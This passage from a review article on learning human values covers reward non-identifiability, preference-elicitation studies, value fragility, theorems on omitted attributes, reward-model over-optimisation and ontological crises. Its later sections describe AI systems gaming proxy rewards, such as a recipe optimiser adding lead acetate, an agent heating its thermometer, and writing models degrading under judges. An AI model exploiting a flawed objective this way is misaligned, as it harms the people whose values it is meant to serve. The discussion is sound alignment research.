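| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

More human-like similarities correlated with higher reward on new actions for every aspect except difficulty, one of the ten tested. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. When they compared only the similarities between a familiar action and a new one, the correlations for the other nine aspects rose to between 0.50 and 0.77.

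The evidence for safer exploration (fewer harmful choices while learning) is mixed. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, agents with more human-like similarities made more choices that people had rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues explain that the extra choices were rated only just below 50, and that these agents made far fewer seriously bad ones.

The significance levels are also overstated. The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for correlations as weak as 0.13, which isn't possible with 20 data points, so the calculation presumably treated repeated runs of the same model as separate observations.

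A control experiment gives clearer evidence that the choice of representation matters. The agent learning morality made about 18 bad choices in 1,000 steps on new actions when it used people's own similarity ratings, compared with 438 when it used similarities based on the length of each description.

The study doesn't show how many judgements a human-like representation would save. Agents converged faster when their similarities were more accurate, but Wynn and colleagues measured this only in simulations where the correct similarities came directly from the scores the agent had to learn. The human ratings were averages over people in the United States, so the agents learned a group's shared judgements, not one person's values. Chatbots that played the same game by reading and writing text made almost no bad choices, which suggests that they already had most of the information in these ratings.

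### What more data cannot fix

Behaviour depends on both what people want and how they decide. Someone who keeps smoking may value cigarettes more than health, or may value health more but be bad at resisting cravings. A machine that served their values would supply cigarettes in the first case and help them quit in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the decision procedure a planner, p, and write behaviour as π = p(R). They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Iris's choice of answer A over B, for instance, fits both of these descriptions:

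If option B has a reward of 0, a person who picks the higher reward will choose option A when its reward is 2. She will also choose A when its reward is −2 if she picks the lower reward.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second description, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair of planner and reward. Reversing both parts takes only a few extra instructions, so a person's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. Other bad explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person has no preferences and just follows the observed behaviour. In another, every action is what the person wanted at that moment, so they never make a mistake.

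A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The other results depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest. But the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what someone values.

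More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine can predict the person's behaviour perfectly. Asking people about their values doesn't fully solve the problem either, since their answers are also behaviour and change with details as small as the order of the questions. The machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want.

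The Bradley–Terry model makes such an assumption. It requires people to choose the option with the higher reward more often, which excludes the reversed Iris. But it would assign smoking the higher reward even for the smoker who wants to quit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of behaviour can yield a well-defined reward that is not the person's own. The person may also change during the observations. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that model human mistakes assume that the way people act stays fixed.

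Some ambiguity would remain even with the right model of how people decide. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart even with unlimited data of various kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons. The scale of the rewards is one example of this ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that changing how randomly a person chooses has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying every reward by a constant. Someone who prefers A to B by 1 point and someone who prefers it by 2 points but chooses twice as randomly will both pick A 73% of the time. This makes it hard to compare how strongly different people feel.

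Demonstrations also leave open where a reward belongs. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, they determine a reward only up to a "potential" Φ, an arbitrary number attached to each state:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state.

Suppose someone always goes through the left-hand door, which leads to a garden. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for being in the garden predicts the same choices as a reward of 0.9 for using the left-hand door and nothing for the garden. If a builder then moves the garden behind the right-hand door, the right-hand door becomes the best choice under the first reward function, but the left-hand door is still best under the second.

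Observing the person after the change would settle this case. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently different environments can transfer to new ones, even if it isn't completely identified. Different environments can also help separate what people want from what they believe. For example, someone may choose the left-hand door because they wrongly think it leads to the garden. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis of ambiguity to such beliefs. But varied environments can't distinguish a planner and reward from their exact opposites, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment.

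## Which questions reveal values and not passing preferences?

Researchers don't yet have a type of question that reliably separates values from passing preferences. Asking for the reason behind a choice helps in principle, because a reason also applies to cases nobody has asked about, while a choice alone may reflect haste, mood or the question's wording. But a language model given hour-long interviews with people predicted their answers to dilemmas no better than a model given no information about them.

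### The reason behind a choice

In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much someone values it, can rate both being vaccinated and being free of flu as good, but it can't show that she wants the first for the sake of the second.

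De Font-Reaulx proposes keeping that link. The value of an outcome o is then r(o), what the person values in it for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes xᵢ:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

In the simplest version, the impact on one outcome works out as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)],

where P is the probability according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and no flu a value of 0, and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −10 × (0.05 − 0.20) = 1.5 to her. If she learns that she is immune anyway, it is worth nothing. If a new nasal spray cuts the risk to 2%, the spray is worth 1.8, so a system could predict that she would prefer it before she has heard of it. A system that had stored only "vaccinated: 1.5" would go on offering vaccines to an immune Miriam and couldn't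 evaluate the spray.

People infer preferences from more basic values all the time. De Font-Reaulx knows nothing about Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone values. De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. That goes too far, because the argument shows that many values follow from others, and there could still be many that don't. The method wouldn't shorten Frankena's list, for instance, because people seem to value everything on it for its own sake.

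The criticism of utility functions also applies less to reinforcement learning, as de Font-Reaulx partly accepts. An agent that is rewarded for being free of flu and has a model of what vaccines do could work out the value of vaccination. But one vaccination doesn't show which outcome the reward should be assigned to. Miriam might have gone because her employer insisted, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

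Knowing the reason for a preference can also show that it is based on a mistake. Someone may want to smoke only because they believe it is harmless. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should then serve what the person wants or what they would want if they knew the facts.

### Choosing the next comparison

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, asks only for choices between two answers but picks each pair to be as informative as possible. After each choice, it does the following:

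1. It fits the person's weights w on the shared reward functions to all their choices so far.
2. It computes a matrix H = Σ σ′(w · φₛ) φₛφₛᵀ + βI, which measures how much those choices have shown about each direction. Here φₛ is the difference between the two answers in question s, measured on the shared reward functions. The slope σ′ is largest, at 0.25, when the model had no idea which answer the person would choose. The constant β is small and I is the identity matrix.
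3. It looks for the difference φ, among those of a given size, that makes φᵀH⁻¹φ largest. This is the direction about which it knows least.
4. It has a language model write two answers that differ in that direction.

Suppose the reward functions are clarity and warmth, and someone has compared two pairs of answers that differed only by one point of clarity. They chose the clearer answer in one pair and the less clear answer in the other, so their estimated weight on clarity is 0. With β = 0.1, the diagonal entries of H are 0.6 for clarity and 0.1 for warmth. Another one-point difference in clarity would score 1/0.6 = 1.7, while a one-point difference in warmth would score 1/0.1 = 10, so the next pair will differ only in warmth.

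Shenfeld and colleagues report that 15 questions chosen this way taught the system as much as over 40 random ones. With simulated users, PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. (The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and a measure of how well the method predicts choices in another.)

The evidence from real people is more limited. Each of 28 volunteers made 30 comparisons, 15 to fit their weights and 15 to test the personalised answers. The personalised answers had a 67% win rate over GPT-4o, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The reward functions came from simulated users, each with two assigned traits such as a preference for long answers, so the result is mainly about style.

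Choosing questions well also doesn't separate values from moods. PReF assumes that a person's weights stay the same, so someone in a hurry throughout the 15 questions will look like someone who values brevity. Its questions also can't cover anything the shared reward functions leave out.

### Interviews by a language model

Open questions let people raise considerations that the researchers hadn't thought of. The main early study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-4 question people for five minutes. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for them to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. The study had 388 participants across three topics.

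The moral task was about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. One participant had no problem with stealing from a large corporation to feed a family, but objected to stealing to get back at the corporation. A plain "yes" to the first case wouldn't have shown that the motive mattered.

On this task, questioning people led to significantly better predictions than having no information about them, but not significantly better than using paragraphs they wrote themselves. With only 20 to 30 people per method, the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 play invented people, and it simulated human answers well on the other two subjects but not on the moral one, which is a reason for caution about methods like PReF that rely heavily on simulated users.

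A more recent study used much longer interviews and had a less encouraging result. In Su, Liu and Hu (2026), *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, a language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked each person ten questions meant to draw out concrete stories, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants also answered 25 dilemmas, most with three to five possible answers, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

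| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the full interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with a summary of the interview | 38.8% |

The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Follow-ups tailored to the person did no better than fixed ones among the 26 people who answered both kinds (40.2% against 39.4%).

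To find out why, Su and colleagues had another language model check the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. This suggests the interviewer asked about the wrong things, since its questions covered ten fixed areas of psychology rather than the kinds of conflict in the dilemmas. But even when a transcript contained relevant evidence, the option this evidence favoured matched the person's choice less often than the most common answer did. What people say about themselves may therefore be a poor guide to what they choose. Or their choices may have been partly arbitrary, which a retest would help to show.

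The interviews did contain information about personality. The model correctly guessed a participant's Myers–Briggs type, one of sixteen personality types, 33% of the time with one guess and 54% with two. *AI and My Values* (2026) similarly finds that a language model can partly recover people's priorities on Schwartz's nineteen values from casual conversation. Its estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the questionnaire results. When participants compared the model's chart of their values with the questionnaire's, without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better.

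### Value cards and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. They count something as a value only if attending to it matters to the person in itself. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is open is a practical concern, but whether they can talk intimately there is part of what they value in friendship.

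Moral graph elicitation starts with a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A participant says what the chatbot should consider, and GPT-4 interviews them about it. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it.

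GPT-4 then writes a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant can correct the card. The list matters most, because two people who both say "honesty" may attend to different things, such as how strong the evidence is or whether the listener could misunderstand. If an existing card appears to express the same value, the software offers that one instead.

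The next step is to compare cards. In this method, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what the other was really about, or balance it against something else that matters. GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most agree, the software draws an arrow between the two cards, labelled with the context. The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

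Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to find the leading values for a context. Support passes from each value to those judged wiser, so if people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the first judgement also counts in favour of D.

They tested the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. The paper also reports that 89% agreed with the outcome, but describes this figure inconsistently. In one place it is the share who thought their own value had a fair position in the graph, and in another it is the share who endorsed a winning value ahead of their own.

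These figures measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a card that doesn't predict their choices. The study comes closest to testing predictions when it asks participants which cards would be wise to apply to their chosen question. They picked cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. But people might approve of agreeable cards whatever the question, and the software favoured cards similar to the participant's own.

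### Values with checkable properties

Even a detailed card needs someone to judge whether an action fits it. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) want a computer to be able to check this. They draw on Schwartz's idea that people rank values by importance, but unlike him, they let the meaning of a value change with context.

In their model, an abstract value branches into more specific ones, and each branch should end in a property that a program can test. Their example is fairness in uHelp, an app for asking one's social network for everyday help. For a group of single mothers, fairness meant giving about as much help as one receives. A group supporting older people rejected this definition because the older people mostly needed help and couldn't be expected to return it. That group took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

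Each property p has an importance I(p) and a degree of satisfaction s(p). The score for a community's behaviour is

alignment = Σ I(p) s(p) / number of properties.

In the worked example, balanced giving has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and even division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The score is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, a community that satisfied both perfectly would score only 0.75.

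A property can also fail to match the value it stands for. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a rule that counts only the help someone has actually given. It would penalise people who keep volunteering but never get picked, so they add a property that counts offers. But their formula for the new property requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, which rewards people for asking for help more often than they offer it, the reverse of what they intended. Because the formula is explicit, a reader can find this mistake much more easily than a similar one in the weights of a reward model.

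### One judgement in several formats

Suppose someone who has found a lump asks a chatbot at midnight whether it could be cancer. They will see a doctor at nine the next morning. Answer A gives the odds plainly, and answer B reassures them and tells them to keep the appointment. Lena prefers B because she thinks the odds can't change anything the person does before nine and would only keep them awake.

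In the changed case, the appointment is six weeks away, and hearing the odds would lead the person to ask for an earlier one.

| Format | What it keeps of Lena's judgement | Prediction for the changed case |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | She chose B, the warmer answer | B |
| Interview | Her reason, in her own words | A, if the model applies the reason correctly |
| Value card | Attend to "what the person can still do with the information" | A |
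| Checkable property, first version | "The answer doesn't mention the odds of serious illness" | B |
| Checkable property, second version | "The answer includes any fact that would change what the person does before the appointment" | A |

More comparisons could correct the first prediction, but only if the shared reward functions included something like the usefulness of information. Both checkable properties are reasonable versions of kindness, but they give different results in the changed case. Osman and d'Inverno expect communities to agree on the abstract values and engineers to write the properties, so an engineer's choice could decide the outcome. The moral graph could produce another result, because it may replace Lena's card with one that other people judged wiser.

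The predictions that Lena will choose A also depend on whether she gave her real reason. She may have chosen B because she was worried about her own health that evening, and thought of the reason she gave only when someone asked. The best check is to put the changed case to her, preferably on another day. If she switches to A, as her stated reason implies, that reason probably did guide her choice. If she still picks B, it was incomplete or wasn't the real one.

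### How the procedure changes the answer

People sometimes state rules that they don't follow. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On that task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written rules than with no information, though this may have been chance. People can also misread questionnaires. One participant in *AI and My Values* realised that she had misread some of the questions only after seeing the model's version of her values.

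Language models that judge on someone's behalf can contradict themselves too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives a model a description of a user and asks both the most that user would pay for an item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the user would pay up to $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, a $10 lamp is a gain of $20 and a $25 chair is a gain of $25, so the chair's price would have to rise by $5 to make the offers equally attractive. The study finds that answers to the two kinds of question aren't consistent in this way.

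An interviewer might also change what people want. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the later judgements of people questioned by GPT-4 and people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. But their groups were small enough that a ten-percentage-point difference on a single question could easily be due to chance.

The stories in moral graph elicitation could have a larger effect, because GPT-4 writes an argument for one side. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that curiosity is a stronger source of achievement. A skilled writer could probably make the opposite change sound wise too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing half the participants each story in reverse would measure this.

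One of their published interviews shows how a card can omit part of a judgement. A Christian participant called abortion murder, and after several questions GPT-4 wrote a card saying that ChatGPT "should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs". The participant agreed with this for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to the participant and asked again, but the participant refused. The third time it asked, the participant said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The card in the published transcript omits that condition, so a chatbot that followed it would encourage a Muslim user's faith, which the participant had objected to.

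## What goes wrong if a small representation leaves something out?

A representation can predict nearly all of people's recorded judgements and still be dangerous to optimise. Those judgements are mostly about ordinary options, but a system that searches for the highest score may find an option unlike any that people judged. The harm depends on how far the omitted value can fall and on whether gains in the other values make up for the loss.

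Suppose a chatbot writes recipes, and people rate each dish by its taste, minus 100 points if it is poisonous. If the taste scores have a variance of 4 and one recipe in 50,000 is poisonous, the poison adds about 100²/50,000 = 0.2 to the variance. Taste alone then explains 4/4.2, or 95%, of the variance in ratings. If the data contain no poisonous recipes, taste explains all of it. A chatbot that searched for the tastiest recipe might still add lead acetate, which is sweet and toxic.

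Methods that look for variation tend to miss values that people share and that nearly every option satisfies. For example, differences between people don't reveal the wish not to be poisoned, because everyone has it, and differences between recipes hardly reveal it, because nearly all recipes are safe to eat.

### Complexity and fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *Value is Fragile* that human value is complex and that losing a single part of it could leave the future almost worthless. His best-known example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

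A made-up example shows how leaving out boredom could do so much damage. Suppose there are a thousand different experiences, each worth 9 or 10 points the first time, and that for people each repetition is worth half as much as the one before. Having each experience once gives at least 9,000 points. A mind without boredom would repeat a 10-point experience a thousand times and count 10,000 points. By human standards, the total would be 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which is less than 20.

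Yudkowsky describes a mind that wants the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done so. He also describes a mind that makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so there may be nobody to enjoy them. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three things whose individual loss would do most to destroy the future's expected value.

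Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind would not reject endless repetition as pointless, because it would judge repetition by its own goals, which contain nothing against it. The need to explore would not give it a permanent equivalent of boredom either, because exploration is useful only until the mind has found a good enough option, which it can then repeat forever.

These examples make it plausible that leaving out a single value would sometimes be disastrous, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it always would be. They provide little evidence about smaller errors, such as giving a value the wrong weight, because each example leaves out a value entirely.

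### Models that judge ordinary cases well

With value learning, nobody has to write complex values down by hand, as MIRI accepted early on. Its 2017 research agenda compares the problem to recognising cats in pictures. It is implausibly hard to program a rule that does this, but a system can learn to do it.

Matthew Barnett makes a stronger claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argues that GPT-4 was already close to providing a function that openly reports how good any outcome is, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He distinguishes this function from an AI system that understands human values and from one that cares about maximising the function. MIRI's researchers had described providing such a function as a hard problem, so he thinks they should now consider alignment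 easier than they did.

In Barnett's summary, they answer that the argument was always about making a system care. Nate Soares of MIRI has written that most of the difficulty is in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. But Barnett's quotations show that specifying the values was also part of the problem. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of a badly specified goal.

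Barnett is largely right about the history, but good answers to ordinary moral questions don't refute the fragility argument, because his own definition of the problem requires a function "that can be optimized safely". The taste model is also right about nearly every recipe, and its one kind of mistake matters only when something searches for recipes it rates highly. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since Yudkowsky earlier asked only for the judgements a person would make. But a person would reject the poisoned recipe if its ingredients were explained. It is still unclear whether the learned function would reject such options when an optimiser has selected them because they score well.

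### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which leaving out something a person values must eventually do harm. In its model, each state of the world s has L attributes that the person cares about, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level bᵢ. A robot is given a proxy for U that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one, and it raises this proxy as far as it can.

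If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes.

This need not be bad, so the main theorem adds a condition. For every number u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds exactly when, for every u and every such proxy, optimisation eventually pushes utility to u or lower, provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for any optimisation method the robot uses.

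How far an attribute can fall makes a large difference. Suppose a budget of 100 can be spent on four attributes, none of which can go below zero. The proxy omits the fourth attribute, and optimizing the proxy splits the budget equally among the other three. The table shows the person's true utility for three ways of combining the amounts.

| Utility | 25 each | Fourth gets 1 | Fourth gets 0.01 | Fourth gets 0 |
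|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of amounts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of square roots | 20 | 18.2 | 17.4 | 17.3 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | 12.9 | 10.5 | 5.9 | No lower limit |

With a plain sum, the other attributes fully replace the fourth, so omitting it causes no loss. With square roots, the loss is 13%. With logarithms, the first three can add at most 10.5 points in total, while the loss from the fourth has no limit. In his examples, Yudkowsky treats boredom and consciousness like the fourth attribute in the last row, but the theorem can't establish whether that is correct.

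In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, the loss is limited. A recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising only revenue plus engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Pushing the other two below zero wouldn't free up resources, because the squares of negative amounts also count towards the limit. The example therefore breaks the theorem's assumption that C rises with each attribute.

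Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead ask how much information about people's values a fixed objective must contain to be safe. Their lower bound is

bits ≥ D / a, where D = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)).

V is the lowest acceptable value. The number v is roughly the value a very capable agent would achieve with an objective unrelated to people's wishes. The number a is the chance that such an agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a = one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software.

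The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one poisoned dish is bad learns nothing about the next. If human values had only a few dimensions, the values of different outcomes would be closely related. The theorem therefore rules out by assumption the kind of compactness that might make a short objective safe. An extension lets an agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not at all between groups.

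### Measurements on reward models

Researchers have measured what happens when they optimise a chatbot against an imperfect reward model. In the usual experiment, a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. Researchers use it to pick the better answer in each pair, train a smaller proxy reward model on those choices, and optimise a chatbot against the proxy. They then score the chatbot's answers with the gold model.

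Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the optimised chatbot gives. A simple way to optimise is to sample N answers and keep the one the proxy rates highest. K is then conventionally calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known results in 2022. In their experiments, the gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of K, then fell as the chatbot kept optimising the proxy (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger proxies gave higher gold scores, while the size of the chatbot made little difference across the two sizes tested. Later work found the same rise and fall in chatbots trained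 directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

In four simulated environments, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed proxies, including one that gave the wrong relative weights to commuting time and smooth driving. With some proxies, true reward dropped suddenly rather than gradually as the agents became more capable.

Aouad and colleagues examined how the number of comparisons M limits the achievable gain. They derived the bound

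gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data cover at most 2M answers and give a learner no information about the rest. The best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n), so the gain grows very slowly with more data.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gain over all tested values of N closely followed √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variance. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. But log M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as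 well (99.0%), and they found the best N by checking the gold scores, which developers can't do when the gold standard is what people want. The theory limits only the gain, so it can't predict how bad the answers become after the peak.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that training a model against a more accurate judge can give worse results. They trained language models to choose the better of two stories, then used these judges to train other models to write. They measured the judges' accuracy by agreement with a gold judge, which had learned from Reddit votes and matched 79% of the votes on new pairs. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But writing models trained with the reasoning judges reached lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons.

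In one run with a reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with a judge that had no special training. In another test, training with a judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better writing model than training with a later version of it that was 82.3% accurate. The reasoning and immediate-answer judges were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups and chose the immediate-answer group's story in 42, nearly an even split.

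The stories also lost variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated stage of the immediate-answer run began with the same line. A judge that compares only two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, so the rating left out something close to the boredom in Yudkowsky's example.

### What the remedies cost

**Uncertainty about omitted values.** Sun and van der Schaar recommend estimating how uncertain a reward model is, often by training several models and checking where their outputs differ. In the logarithmic budget example, suppose a planner assigns the fourth attribute a 10% chance of mattering. To maximise expected utility, it spends 3.2 on that attribute. It then scores 11.6 points if the attribute matters, and loses only 0.1 points compared with ignoring it if it doesn't. But this works only if the planner includes the attribute as a possibility. Several models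 trained on the recipe data may all have learned only taste, and would then all rate lead acetate as an improvement.

Including a value with roughly the right weight isn't always enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy reward gives a little credit for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. The agent stays at that step forever, because going on to the goal would mean spending a very long time in an ordinary state, which would lower its average reward.

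Optimising harder for a measure that leaves something out can make a bad result more likely. If recipes are judged only by taste, and the rare poisonous ones always taste best, choosing the tastiest of 16 gives a poisonous recipe about 0.03% of the time, while choosing the tastiest of 8,192 does so about 15% of the time. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy and some level of optimisation will beat an uninformed starting point, however little information about values the proxy contains, but they don't show how to find that level in practice.

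A limit that is too tight prevents real improvements. Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training kept the writing model close to its starting point. The peak gold rating was 357 with a tight limit and 1,122 with the loosest limit they tried.

A stricter limit forbids the robot from changing anything its proxy doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to specify what the robot must leave alone. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* proposes motivations that rule out certain kinds of action directly. These motivations don't have to resemble human values as long as the system behaves safely on every dangerous input it actually meets. The essay acknowledges that a system with long-term goals may look for the nearest harmful plan that its rules don't exclude.

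A small representation can work if people keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy with only two attributes is enough to reach the best possible state, if the robot leaves the other attributes unchanged and people keep updating the pair. At each update, people choose the attribute where extra resources would help most and the one where they would help least. For example, suppose four attributes start at 10, 20, 30 and 40, and utility is logarithmic. The robot first evens out the 10 and the 40, then the 20 and the 30, which leaves all four at 25.

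The people in this example must know how much every attribute matters at each step, so even a small proxy requires them to know a lot. They must also respond faster than the robot changes the world. For reward models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. Asking again also requires someone to recognise that the situation is new. For example, a person who tastes the sweetened dish without knowing what is in it would give it a high rating.

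## How can a value be translated into a new set of concepts?

Nobody has a general method for translating a value into new concepts, but researchers have proposed several partial ones. A system could match the states in its old model of the world to states in the new one by how they behave. It could also rely on concepts that any good model must contain in some form, or list what the old concept might mean in the new model and have a person choose. The experiments so far are small, and involve a corridor, a video game and pictures of faces.

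### When the atoms disappear

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) illustrates an ontological crisis with an imagined agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can no longer work out which states of the world satisfy its goal.

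Programmers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. But an agent that cared only about a thermometer reading could heat the thermometer and leave the room cold. De Blanc rejects this approach because people want the agent to change the world, and its observations are only a proxy for those changes.

De Blanc's method translates the goal instead. It applies to simple models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent takes an action x, the state changes with known probabilities, and the agent makes an observation that depends on the new state. In the old model, the matrix T₀ˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and A₀ holds the probabilities of each observation. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding matrices for the new model.

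The translation φ (phi) gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. If U(o) is the value of an old state o, then the value of a new state s is

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ U(o) φ(o | s), summed over all old states.

For example, if a new state corresponds to a perfect old state (value 1) with probability 0.7 and to a worthless one otherwise, its value is 0.7.

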